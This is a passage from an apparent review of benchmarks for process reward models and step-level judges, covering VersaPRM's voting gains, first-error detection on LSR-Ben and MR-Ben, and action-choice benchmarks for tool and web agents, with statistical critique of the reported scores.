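With 150 questions, each question is worth 0.67 points. The Qwen judge's gain of 0.20 in history therefore amounts to a third of a question, and its gains in law and philosophy to half a question each. These fractions arise because the published scores seem to be averages over repeated votes. Most of the scores correspond to a multiple of a tenth of a question, as they would if the researchers drew 16 of the 128 solutions ten times and averaged the results. The tables have no error bars.

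A rough test is still possible, because the judge affects the gain only where it turns a wrong vote right or a right vote wrong. If it had no skill, the two kinds of change would be about equally likely. The Qwen judge's 2.00 points in chemistry are a net gain of three questions. Even if it fixed three and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time. Math-Shepherd's 3.34 points in physics are a net gain of five questions, and chance would produce a five-to-none split, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time.

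The 4.80 points in mathematics are a net gain of about seven questions. How easily chance could explain that gain depends on how many votes the judge changed. If it fixed eight and spoiled one, chance would produce such a split about 4 per cent of the time. If it fixed twelve and spoiled five, chance would do so 14 per cent of the time. Averaging over several draws makes the uncertainty somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, but the result still depends partly on which 150 questions the researchers happened to pick.

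So the table can't be used to rank law, history and philosophy for the math-trained PRMs, or even to show that any one of those gains differs from zero. Pooling the subjects outside mathematics and four related subjects (physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science) gives a larger sample of about 1,300 questions. On these, the Qwen judge gained 0.40 points and Math-Shepherd 0.45, which is five or six questions each. Three other math-trained PRMs gained between 0.10 and 0.86 points. If a judge changed the result on 100 of the questions, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way. A true gain as large as the 4.80 points in mathematics is therefore very unlikely in these subjects, though a small one is quite possible.

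VersaPRM's pooled gain on the same questions was 3.31 points, or about 43 questions. A gain that large would be hard to attribute to chance even if the judge had changed the result on 400 questions.

### How Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM

The training set, MMLU-Pro-CoT-Train, uses 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, with at most 500 per subject and none from the test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. Zeng and colleagues removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098.

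A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. It knew the right answer, and its instructions defined three grades of step. A good step is correct, easy to verify and useful. An "OK" step is correct but adds little. A bad step is wrong, irrelevant, hard to verify or a dead end. This definition of an error is broader than ProcessBench's, since a true but irrelevant statement can count as bad. The labelling model found a bad step in 47,163 solutions and none in 36,935. (A later section deals with how accurate these labels are.)

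In each solution, the steps before the first bad one are then labeled 1, the bad step is labeled −1, and any later steps are discarded. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Napoleon fought in World War 1. In one solution, the first step is that Napoleon died in 1821, the second is that France joined the war in 1812, and the answer is yes. The first step is labeled 1, the second −1, and the answer is left out of the training data.

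As in most of PRM800K, the labels stop at the first error. Each flawed solution therefore contributes exactly one negative example, and only about 10 per cent of the 487,380 labelled steps are bad. The PRM is also never trained to score steps that come after an error. That may be one reason the min rule beat the last-step rule. Under min, one low score at the error is enough to give the whole solution a low score, while the last-step rule relies on the final step, which often had no label in flawed solutions.

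The team also had the 70B model plant errors in correct solutions, much as PRMBench does, which produced 73,829 more bad steps. Training on them did not significantly improve results overall, so VersaPRM is trained without them.

### The gain in law

In law, VersaPRM raised the accuracy of the vote from 35.93 to 43.86 per cent, a gain of 7.93 points. The abstract of *VersaPRM* compares this with a gain of 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results show a gain of only 0.35 for that judge. Math-Shepherd gained 1.31, so the figure in the abstract most likely comes from the wrong column. Zeng and colleagues kept it in the abstract of the version published at ICML in July 2025. The error overstates the math-trained PRM's gain by about one point, which is between one and two of the 145 questions.

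VersaPRM's own gain in law is a net 11 or 12 questions. If it corrected 20 answers and spoiled 8, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the margin of error on the gain would be around seven points. VersaPRM is probably useful in law, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Law was also its best subject of the fourteen, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true gain. The average gain across all subjects, 4.07 points, is a safer figure.

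LlamaPRM800K is a better comparison for VersaPRM than the Qwen judge, which has a different base model. The team built LlamaPRM800K, a PRM, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PRM800K, then trained it further on the fourteen subjects to produce VersaPRM. LlamaPRM800K gained 0.97 points in law and 3.00 in mathematics, so the extra training added about 7 points in law and 3.5 in mathematics.

Familiarity with the test format can't fully explain VersaPRM's improvement in mathematics. It may have contributed, since the training and test questions come from the same collection and the same model wrote both sets of solutions. To check this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random selection of equal size from all subjects. The second did better, both in mathematics and elsewhere. VersaPRM also kept a similar advantage over the math-trained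 PRMs when a different model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote the test solutions.

### What a better vote leaves untested

The vote does not depend on whether the judge has found the real error. In the invented law question, the second step of each B solution was faulty. If the judge had swapped the two steps' scores, giving the lower one to the first step, the min scores and the result of the vote would have been the same.

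A judge could even do well without assessing the reasoning. Every solution ends with a line of the form "the answer is (D)". A judge with some legal knowledge can give that line a low score when the letter is wrong, and under the min rule one low score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. VersaPRM's training encourages this, because the labelling instructions count a step as bad if it contradicts the right answer. Some of VersaPRM's gain may therefore come from judging outcomes.

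Beam search offers some evidence that VersaPRM does more than recognise the correct answer letter. In beam search, a model starts several solutions at once, the judge scores them after each step, and only the best ones continue. The judge therefore has to rate unfinished solutions, before any answer letter appears. VersaPRM produced better results than LlamaPRM800K with this method too, over all subjects together. But better final answers do not show that the judge correctly identified which steps were wrong.

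Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues warned of lucky right answers in mathematics, and these are easier to reach when the answer is one of ten letters. A judge that correctly gives a lucky solution a low score also takes votes away from the right answer, so good step-level judgment can lower its result on the test. Most legal work also has no list of options, and Zeng and colleagues name harder, open-ended problems as the next thing to test.

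The main results rest on solutions from one weak model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and probably subtler ones, but the team tried only one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and only on the law questions. VersaPRM again beat the plain vote and the Qwen judge, but the accuracies plotted for all three methods lie roughly between 67 and 69 per cent, a range of about three questions. Zeng and colleagues call the finding preliminary but also treat it as disproof of the idea that reasoning models gain little from such a vote, and three questions are too few to disprove it.

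All the judges in the test were PRMs that output only a score. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points this out and compares such PRMs with outcome reward models and with judges that write out their reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two judges built on the same base model chose among 32 solutions to physics questions, though neither had been trained on physics. The judge that wrote a critique chose correctly about 73 per cent of the time, and the one that only gave scores about 64 per cent. The weak gains of math-trained PRMs in law and history therefore may not carry over to prompted judges, which also reason before they answer.

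## LSR-Ben: finding the first error in science and logic problems

Checking whether a judge found the faulty step requires solutions in which someone has marked the first error. A vote over exam answers can't show this. Researchers began marking first errors in solutions outside mathematics in 2023.

### BIG-Bench Mistake and MR-Ben

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) released BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. The puzzles include sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing brackets in the right order. Spotting the mistakes takes no expertise, and the human labellers almost always agreed on them, but GPT-4, the best judge at the time, gave the right answer for only 52.9 per cent of the solutions. The benchmark is much less of a test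 for the reasoning models released since. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata report that OpenAI's o3 scored between 64.3 per cent (word sorting) and 92.0 per cent (tracking swapped objects).

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It contains 5,975 human-labelled solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and coding. In the coding solutions, each line of code is a step. The judge has to decide whether a solution is right, identify the first wrong step and explain the error, and one score combines the three tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview led with scores of 69.8 in mathematics, 54.3 in medicine and 46.1 in logic.

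Pisano and Navigli (2026) tested PRMs on MR-Ben in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, using only first-error F1 because most PRMs can't explain an error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong math-trained PRM, scored 55.5 in mathematics and averaged 28.2 in the five other subjects they used. In logic it scored 19.0, where uniform guessing would score about 16. The comparison between subjects is unusually well controlled, because the same three language models wrote the solutions in every subject and the labelling procedure was the same.

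### What LSR-Ben contains

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LSR-Ben*, a set of 3,595 solutions, to test PRMs outside mathematics. It covers four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, with about 400 solutions for each, roughly half of them flawed. It uses the same task as ProcessBench and the same score, first-error F1.

The science problems come from MMLU-Pro, the exam collection behind the VersaPRM test. The logic problems come from five existing datasets:

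- Deductive problems ask what follows from a set of stated premises.
- Inductive problems give examples of lists of numbers being transformed, and the solver has to work out the rule.
- Abductive problems give some rules and an observation, and ask for the deepest cause that would explain it.
- Analogical problems ask which of four short stories most resembles a given one.
- Mixed problems are exam-style questions that may call for several of these skills.

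Fifteen models generated the solutions, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while ProcessBench used twelve models from two families. The solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with about 7 in ProcessBench. Three people marked the first error in each flawed solution and classified it as a knowledge, factual, logical, computational or "other" error. A knowledge error is a false claim from outside the problem, while a factual error contradicts something the problem states. A logical error is a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a computational error is a miscalculation.

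The mix of types varies widely between fields. The figures are percentages of each field's errors.

| Field | Average steps | Knowledge | Factual | Computational | Logical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 13.7 | 43.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| Physics | 12.6 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 44.1 | 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 13.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 46.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 9.5 |
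| Deductive | 21.1 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 1.0 |
| Inductive | 10.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| Abductive | 13.3 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Analogical | 16.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 8.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.5 |

Almost half of the chemistry errors are calculation mistakes, which a judge trained on mathematics ought to recognise. These mistakes are rare in biology, where the most common errors are false claims about the subject. The logic columns partly reflect how the datasets were designed. For example, the deductive problems are meant to need no outside knowledge.

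An arithmetic check can miss an error in scientific knowledge. In one MR-Ben question, helium escapes through a pinhole 5.33 times as fast as an unknown gas, and the solver must identify the gas from four options. By Graham's law, a gas escapes at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its molar mass. Helium's molar mass is 4, so the unknown gas has a molar mass of 4 × 5.33², or about 114, which makes it octane. A hypothetical solution might state the law without the square root, calculate 4 × 5.33 = 21.3, and pick methane, at 16, as the nearest option. The multiplication is right and the choice follows from it, so a judge can find the error in the first line only by checking the law itself.

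### The scores

Sun and colleagues tested 13 PRMs and 11 prompted judges. The table gives first-error F1 for seven of them, with ProcessBench in the top row. The second column gives the estimated score for uniform guessing, calculated from the average solution lengths. "Planning PRM" is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B after Pisano and Navigli trained it further on automatically generated planning puzzles.

| Field | Uniform guess | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Planning PRM | VersaPRM | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
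|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 13 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 51.5 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 83.4 |
| Biology | 7 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 23.7 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| Physics | 7 | 34.6 | 48.7 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 61.5 | 52.7 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | 7 | 32.5 | 40.8 | 34.6 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 43.7 | 55.3 |
| Computer science | 7 | 20.1 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 69.4 |
| Deductive | 5 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 11.3 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 48.3 |
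| Inductive | 9 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 25.6 | 39.3 | 67.5 | 61.1 | 76.0 |
| Abductive | 7 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 54.4 | 71.3 |
| Analogical | 6 | 40.7 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 38.6 | 55.2 |
| Mixed | 11 | 27.7 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 41.0 | 52.3 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| LSR-Ben average | 7 | 26.5 | 37.4 | 28.8 | 34.1 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 63.8 |

All 24 judges scored lower on LSR-Ben than on the math benchmark ProcessBench, and the math-trained PRMs dropped the most. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score dropped by 47 points, more than twice as much as Gemini's. The best prompted judge leads the best PRM by 5 points on ProcessBench and by 26 on LSR-Ben.

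The subject probably does not explain the whole 47-point drop, because LSR-Ben's solutions are also longer and come from newer models, whose mistakes may be subtler. MR-Ben avoids that problem, and the same 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 27 points lower there on other subjects than on mathematics. The change of subject therefore seems to account for a good part of the drop.

Seven of the eleven math-trained PRMs average below 20. The weakest, Llemma-OPRM-7B, averages 9.3, compared with 45.9 on ProcessBench, and Llemma-MetaMath-7B averages 13.2. Both Llemma models show little sign of skill here, since a uniform guess would score about 7, and the better blind guesser from the ProcessBench discussion would score about 12 if its fixed position were right for a tenth of the flawed solutions.

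Nearly all the PRMs do badly on the abductive problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the PRM trained on human labels in the ProcessBench study, scored 2.0. It accepted 93.1 per cent of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 1.0 per cent of the flawed ones, or 2 out of 200. Even the 72-billion-parameter PRM located the error in only 4.5 per cent. VersaPRM, which scored 40.0, is the exception among the PRMs in the table.

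Increasing model size helped more outside mathematics than in it. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to the 72-billion-parameter one added 5 points on ProcessBench and 11 on LSR-Ben, where the gain in computer science was 26 points. Larger models generally have more knowledge, which would help with knowledge errors, but the two PRMs also differ by 15 points on deductive problems, which require no outside knowledge.

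The planning puzzles barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score but raised its score in eight of the nine LSR-Ben fields. Most of these gains are small. Each field has about 200 flawed solutions, so the margin of error for a judge's accuracy on them is around six or seven points. The consistency of the gains is therefore better evidence than any single gain.

VersaPRM's chemistry results support the doubts about testing judges by a vote, because they show that a judge can be good at picking chemistry answers but poor at finding the step where a chemistry solution goes wrong. Chemistry was one of VersaPRM's best subjects in the voting test, with a gain of 7.46 points. On LSR-Ben it scores 22.4 in chemistry, below even Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K at 27.3. This is despite the fact that VersaPRM may have trained on some of the questions, since its training set and LSR-Ben both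 draw on MMLU-Pro.

The prompted judges produced these scores with extended reasoning switched off. With it on, GPT-5.5 rose from 50.1 to 58.9, while Gemini gained less than a point. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gained 19.5 points on ProcessBench but 3.2 on LSR-Ben, and its score on abductive problems fell from 19.0 to 5.8. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make up for a small model's weakness outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that it leads to overthinking in analogical problems, but four of the seven models they tested improved on those problems.

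### A cut-off fitted on forty examples

PRMs that output a score for each step need a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts. For five such PRMs (VersaPRM, Universal-PRM-7B and the three Llemma models), Sun and colleagues fitted the cut-off separately in each field. They chose the one with the highest F1 on 20 flawed and 20 flawless solutions, and excluded those 40 from the test.

This gives the five PRMs an advantage, because their cut-offs were set partly with labelled examples from each field. The Qwen PRMs and the planning PRM got no such adjustment. On ProcessBench, the cut-offs were set using only the grade-school problems. VersaPRM would probably perform worse than its score of 44.3 for a user with no labelled biology solutions.

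The advantage is unreliable, however. With 20 flawed examples, each solution changes the measured accuracy by 5 points, so the choice of cut-off depends heavily on chance. VersaPRM accepted 81.6 per cent of the flawless solutions in computer science, 24.2 per cent in physics and 10.5 per cent in deductive reasoning. The fitting probably explains at least part of this wide variation.

VersaPRM's average lead of 7.6 points over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is therefore hard to interpret. More than half of it comes from the abductive problems, and without them the lead is 4 points. Training on fourteen subjects may well have helped, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the cut-offs.

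### Overlooked errors and false alarms

A judge can fail on a flawed solution by flagging a sound step before the first error, or by accepting the sound steps and then missing the error. Sun and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the four best PRMs and the four best prompted judges. The last column below is the share of flawless solutions each judge accepted, averaged over the nine fields.

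| Judge | Flagged too early (%) | Passed over the error (%) | Flawless solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| Planning PRM | 20.4 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| VersaPRM | 19.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Kimi-K2 (prompted) | 22.4 | 35.8 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (prompted) | 26.0 | 28.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompted) | 41.7 | 18.1 | 69.2 |
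| Gemini 3.8 Flash (prompted) | 24.3 | 24.4 | 86.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to overlook errors, while prompted judges tend to report too many. The evidence for the claim about PRMs is strong. They missed 52.7 per cent of first errors on average, compared with 26.6 per cent for the prompted judges, and every PRM in the table missed more than every prompted judge.

The claim that prompted judges over-report errors is much weaker. They flagged too early in 28.6 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 22.7 per cent for the PRMs, but without GPT-5.5 their average would be 24.2 per cent. The best prompted judge also accepted more of the flawless solutions than the best PRM did. GPT-5.5 clearly does over-report, since it flagged a sound step more than twice as often as it missed the real mistake.

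PRMs can also reject correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted at least 83 per cent of the flawless solutions in each of eight fields, but only 30.5 per cent of the inductive ones. Inductive problems require guessing a general rule from a few examples, which would be a mistake in a proof, so a math-trained judge may be penalising the method itself. On planning puzzles, Pisano and Navigli found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K accepted every flawless solution but located only 0.8 per cent of the errors, while Skywork-PRM-7B accepted no flawless solutions.

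How someone asks the question matters too. Tyen and colleagues prompted the same models in three ways: once about the whole solution, once per step, and once per step with written reasoning. Accuracy on flawless solutions fell considerably from the first method to the third. They suggest that each extra check is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps, independently each time, it will flag something in a flawless solution of n steps with probability

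1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of wrongly rejecting a flawless solution is then 23 per cent for 5 steps and about 50 per cent for 14. A judge that is quite reliable on single steps can therefore reject half of the flawless solutions in a set like LSR-Ben. The overall accuracy figures for BIG-Bench Mistake only partly reflect this problem, since about 85 per cent of the solutions in that benchmark have wrong answers.

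The two kinds of judge also tend to miss different errors. The PRMs missed 67.2 per cent of knowledge errors, their worst type, and 54.7 per cent of computational errors. The prompted judges missed 28.9 per cent of knowledge errors and 36.3 per cent of computational ones. GPT-5.5 missed 15.5 per cent of knowledge errors but 43.2 per cent of computational ones, perhaps because its extended reasoning was off. Sun and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of judge, but the prompted judges missed fewer errors of both types than the PRMs, so a PRM might add little beyond lower cost.

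### A benchmark where mathematics was harder

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking of fields. Its questions come with pictures, and its judges are general models that can read images. GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions to create the part that tests step judgment. The score averages a first-error measure and a measure over all steps, and a random baseline scores 29.6.

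| Judge | Science | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 67.3 | 64.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 |

Only 322 of the 3,703 items in this part are mathematics, but gaps of 17 and 29 points are too large for the small sample to explain. The kinds of item are a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues print one precalculus problem that exists only as a picture, with written options that refer to "option B in the image", so a judge that misreads the picture can't check the algebra.

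Many of the inserted errors outside mathematics may also be easy to spot. In one sample, the question is what a roped-off area in a museum is for. The solution's steps support displaying artwork until an inserted one states that the lights suit business meetings. In this part of the benchmark, the judge also receives the correct answer, so it can notice the contradiction without much reasoning. LSR-Ben instead uses errors that models made on their own, and its judges don't see the answer.

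The choice of judges also matters, because MPBench's step test includes no math-trained PRM. On MR-Ben, which is text only and uses natural errors, GPT-4o scored 42.6 in mathematics, lower than in any other subject except logic. But mathematics was the best subject for the o1 models and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Mathematics therefore seems easier to judge mainly for models trained heavily in it. Gemini 2.0 Thinking doesn't fit this pattern. It is a reasoning model, yet mathematics was its worst subject on MPBench, which suggests that the pictures account for some of the reversal. A fair test would give the same judges natural errors in text and match the problems for difficulty across fields, which none of these benchmarks does.

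## ToolPRMBench and WebRewardBench: choosing between two agent actions

Choosing the better of several possible next actions is simpler than finding the first error in a long run. Developers also often use step-level judges this way. The agent proposes a few actions, the judge scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, point out that the agent has to choose before it acts, because it can't, for example, book eight plane tickets and then keep the right one.

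ToolPRMBench tests how well judges choose between two actions for agents that call tools, and WebRewardBench does the same for agents that use web pages. On ToolPRMBench, math-trained PRMs do about as well as random guessing on average.

### What a ToolPRMBench item contains

An item has four parts, (h, a⁺, a⁻, m). The history h holds the user's instruction and everything the agent has done and seen so far. Action a⁺ is the correct next action, and a⁻ is a plausible but wrong one. The last part, m, describes the available tools. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items in which the judge prefers a⁺. With two options in random order, a judge that guesses or always picks the first option gets 50 per cent.

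In one item, a user asks an agent to find the files with "test" in their names, and the agent does so. The user then asks it to copy the images and text files into a backup_tests directory. The right action only changes the working directory, while the wrong one calls the copy command with the files' full paths.

The copy command in this set of tools accepts only names in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. A judge that relies on general knowledge of computers would wrongly choose copying by path, because that works on an ordinary command line. A judge that rewards visible progress would make the same mistake, because changing directory copies nothing. To get the item right, the judge has to read the tool description and keep track of the agent's current directory.

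Li and colleagues built the items from four existing collections of tool-use tasks: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. They obtained the wrong actions in two ways.

Offline sampling starts from a reference run that completes the task. At each step, a model is given the correct history and proposes the next action. If the proposal means the same as the reference action, Li and colleagues discard it. Otherwise the two actions form an item. The proposal is never carried out, and the next step starts from the reference history. Each item therefore contains one deviation, such as looking for a room at the wrong hour, without its consequences.

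For BFCL and ToolSandbox, Li and colleagues used online sampling. They let a model attempt the whole task and kept only the failed runs. A second model, which saw a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a corrected action. These items contain the kinds of history that agents produce, including clumsy but harmless steps. But their labels depend on the second model's ability to find the first error, a skill that LSR-Ben showed to be unreliable. Three language models then checked the items from both methods (a later section covers how well this filtering works).

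### The scores

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The last column is the average of the four subsets.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma-7b-prm (PRM) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (listed as a PRM) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
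| Web-Shepherd-8B (web PRM) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (prompted) | 42.4 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted) | 66.1 | 68.6 | 35.2 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B (prompted) | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (prompted) | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku (prompted) | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |

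The three commercial models average 73 to 75 per cent overall and 84 to 85 per cent on the three subsets other than BFCL. All three score below 50 per cent on BFCL, an odd result that the section on label reliability discusses. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The benchmark has 984 items, according to Li and colleagues. A judge that guessed at random on every item would score within about 3 points of 50 in 95 per cent of cases, so an average in that range is consistent with guessing. The real margin is wider, for two reasons.

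One is that the average gives each subset the same weight, whatever its size, so noise in the smallest subset counts as much as the result from the largest. The other is that the scores seem to come from fewer items. Li and colleagues set aside 542 of the BFCL and ToolSandbox items to train judges of their own, which left 445 for testing. Some of the scores fit only this smaller set. Llemma's 45.0 on BFCL, for example, is 50 right answers out of 111, and no whole number of the full 354 BFCL items gives that figure. With 118, 86, 111 and 130 test items in the four subsets, the margin of error for a guesser's average is

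1.96 × ¼ × √(0.25/118 + 0.25/86 + 0.25/111 + 0.25/130) ≈ 4.7 points

The averages of all four PRMs fall within that margin of 50, and those of the commercial models are far outside it.

### Does training on mathematics explain the result?

Li and colleagues conclude that PRMs trained for mathematics or web navigation do not transfer directly to tool use. This holds for the PRMs they tested, but the comparison is weaker evidence about mathematics training in general.

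Math-Shepherd and the Llemma PRMs are old models that were never strong. They scored close to chance even on the mathematics in *PRMBench*, so they had little skill to lose on tasks outside mathematics.

The entry called Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not be a PRM. That name belongs to a language model for solving mathematics problems, and Li and colleagues cite the technical report on that model family. The family's PRM, which did well on ProcessBench, is called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. If the entry is a shortened name for that PRM, then a strong judge of mathematics failed strikingly here. If it is the plain language model, the results cover only two math-trained PRMs, both weak.

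Size is another possible explanation. The four PRMs have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and general models of that size do no better when prompted, with LLaMA-3-8B averaging 44.8 and Qwen3-8B 53.7. Web-Shepherd-8B, which Kim and colleagues built by training Qwen3-8B on web navigation, scores 4.5 points below the original model, a gap that could be due to chance. Qwen3-14B, with no training as a judge, reaches 63.0. But size alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since LLaMA-3-70B averages only 53.6.

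The format may also favour the prompted judges, which see the two actions side by side. A PRM normally scores one step at a time, so its choice depends on comparing two separate scores. Li and colleagues do not explain how they turned the PRMs' scores into choices.

### Scores far below 50 per cent

Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not seem to be guessing, even though its average is near 50 per cent. All four of its subset scores lie outside the range that guessing would normally produce, but two are above it and two below, so they cancel out in the average. The scores range from 29.7 per cent on GTA to 69.4 on ToolTalk. On GTA, it picked the right action in 35 of 118 items. Random guessing would give a result that far from half, in either direction, less than once in 10,000 tries. Math-Shepherd's 33.6 on ToolTalk is also too low to be luck.

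Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7 on GTA, so reversing every choice it made would give a score of 70.3. A judge this far below chance must be responding to something that differs between right and wrong actions, but it usually prefers the wrong action.

Length or format might explain the judge's low scores. Some errors in the benchmark consist of an agent replying in plain language when it should have called a tool, or the other way round. A judge trained on written solutions might prefer whichever action reads more like prose, so its score would depend on how often that action is right in a given subset. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues don't analyse the low scores. The sampling method can't be the whole explanation, because GTA and ToolTalk both seem to rely on offline sampling, yet this judge scored lowest on GTA and highest on ToolTalk.

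A judge that systematically prefers wrong actions does more harm than one that guesses. Li and colleagues tested this by having various judges pick the best of eight candidates for agents working on GTA and BFCL tasks. Judges with higher accuracy on the benchmark helped the agents more, and judges with accuracy below 50 per cent often made them worse. Picking at random from eight candidates should do about as well, on average, as a single attempt, so a judge that lowers the success rate is probably favouring bad actions. The test covers only two of the four subsets, but it suggests that benchmark accuracy reflects how useful a judge is in practice.

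### WebRewardBench: one right action and four wrong ones

Kim and colleagues released WebRewardBench with Web-Shepherd, their PRM for web agents. The benchmark has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and 69 from WebArena, a set of simulated sites for which the team recorded its own demonstrations. At each step, the judge scores five actions: the one from the demonstration and four wrong ones that language models proposed.

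An action that differs from the demonstration is not necessarily wrong. For example, a person might click on a search box before typing in it, while an agent types straight away. Kim and colleagues removed such cases with rules and then by hand. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 100 pairs from an existing training set for web judges and found that 30 of the supposedly wrong actions were valid, which suggests that the manual check was worthwhile.

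The benchmark reports three measures:

- Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the right action gets the highest score. Guessing earns 20 per cent.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 if the right action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/5, and then averages over all steps. Guessing earns (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or 45.7 per cent.
- Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge ranks the right action first at every step. The tasks average 3.5 steps, and a guesser would get a three-step task right 0.8 per cent of the time.

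Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini's mean reciprocal rank is 45 to 48 on the three parts of Mind2Web. Random guessing would produce about the same scores, so they are not evidence of partial success.

### Checklists and Web-Shepherd

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, such as searching for a product, filtering the results and adding an item to the basket. For each proposed action, it then writes some feedback and judges whether each subgoal is complete, in progress or not done. With L subgoals, the score is

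score = (1/L) × Σ [P(complete) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

where the sum runs over the subgoals and P is the probability that the model gives to each verdict. Suppose, in an invented case, that the judge is 90 per cent sure that the search is complete and gives 10 per cent to "in progress". That subgoal contributes 0.95. If the filter gets 10 per cent for "complete" and 60 for "in progress", it contributes 0.4. If the basket contributes 0, the action's score is 1.35 / 3 = 0.45. In the main tests, Web-Shepherd did this five times per action and averaged the results.

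Its training data came from people who carried out tasks on 50 websites, which gave 9,473 right actions. Language models supplied 30,960 wrong alternatives.

The table shows step accuracy for judges that read the page as text. The Mind2Web column combines the results for its three parts. The reference checklists come with the benchmark.

| Judge | Reference checklist | Mind2Web | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
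| Guessing | – | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | no | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | no | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (prompted) | yes | 32.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude-3.7-sonnet (prompted) | yes | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | yes | 41.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | yes | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Web-Shepherd-3B (PRM) | yes | 79.5 | 85.5 |
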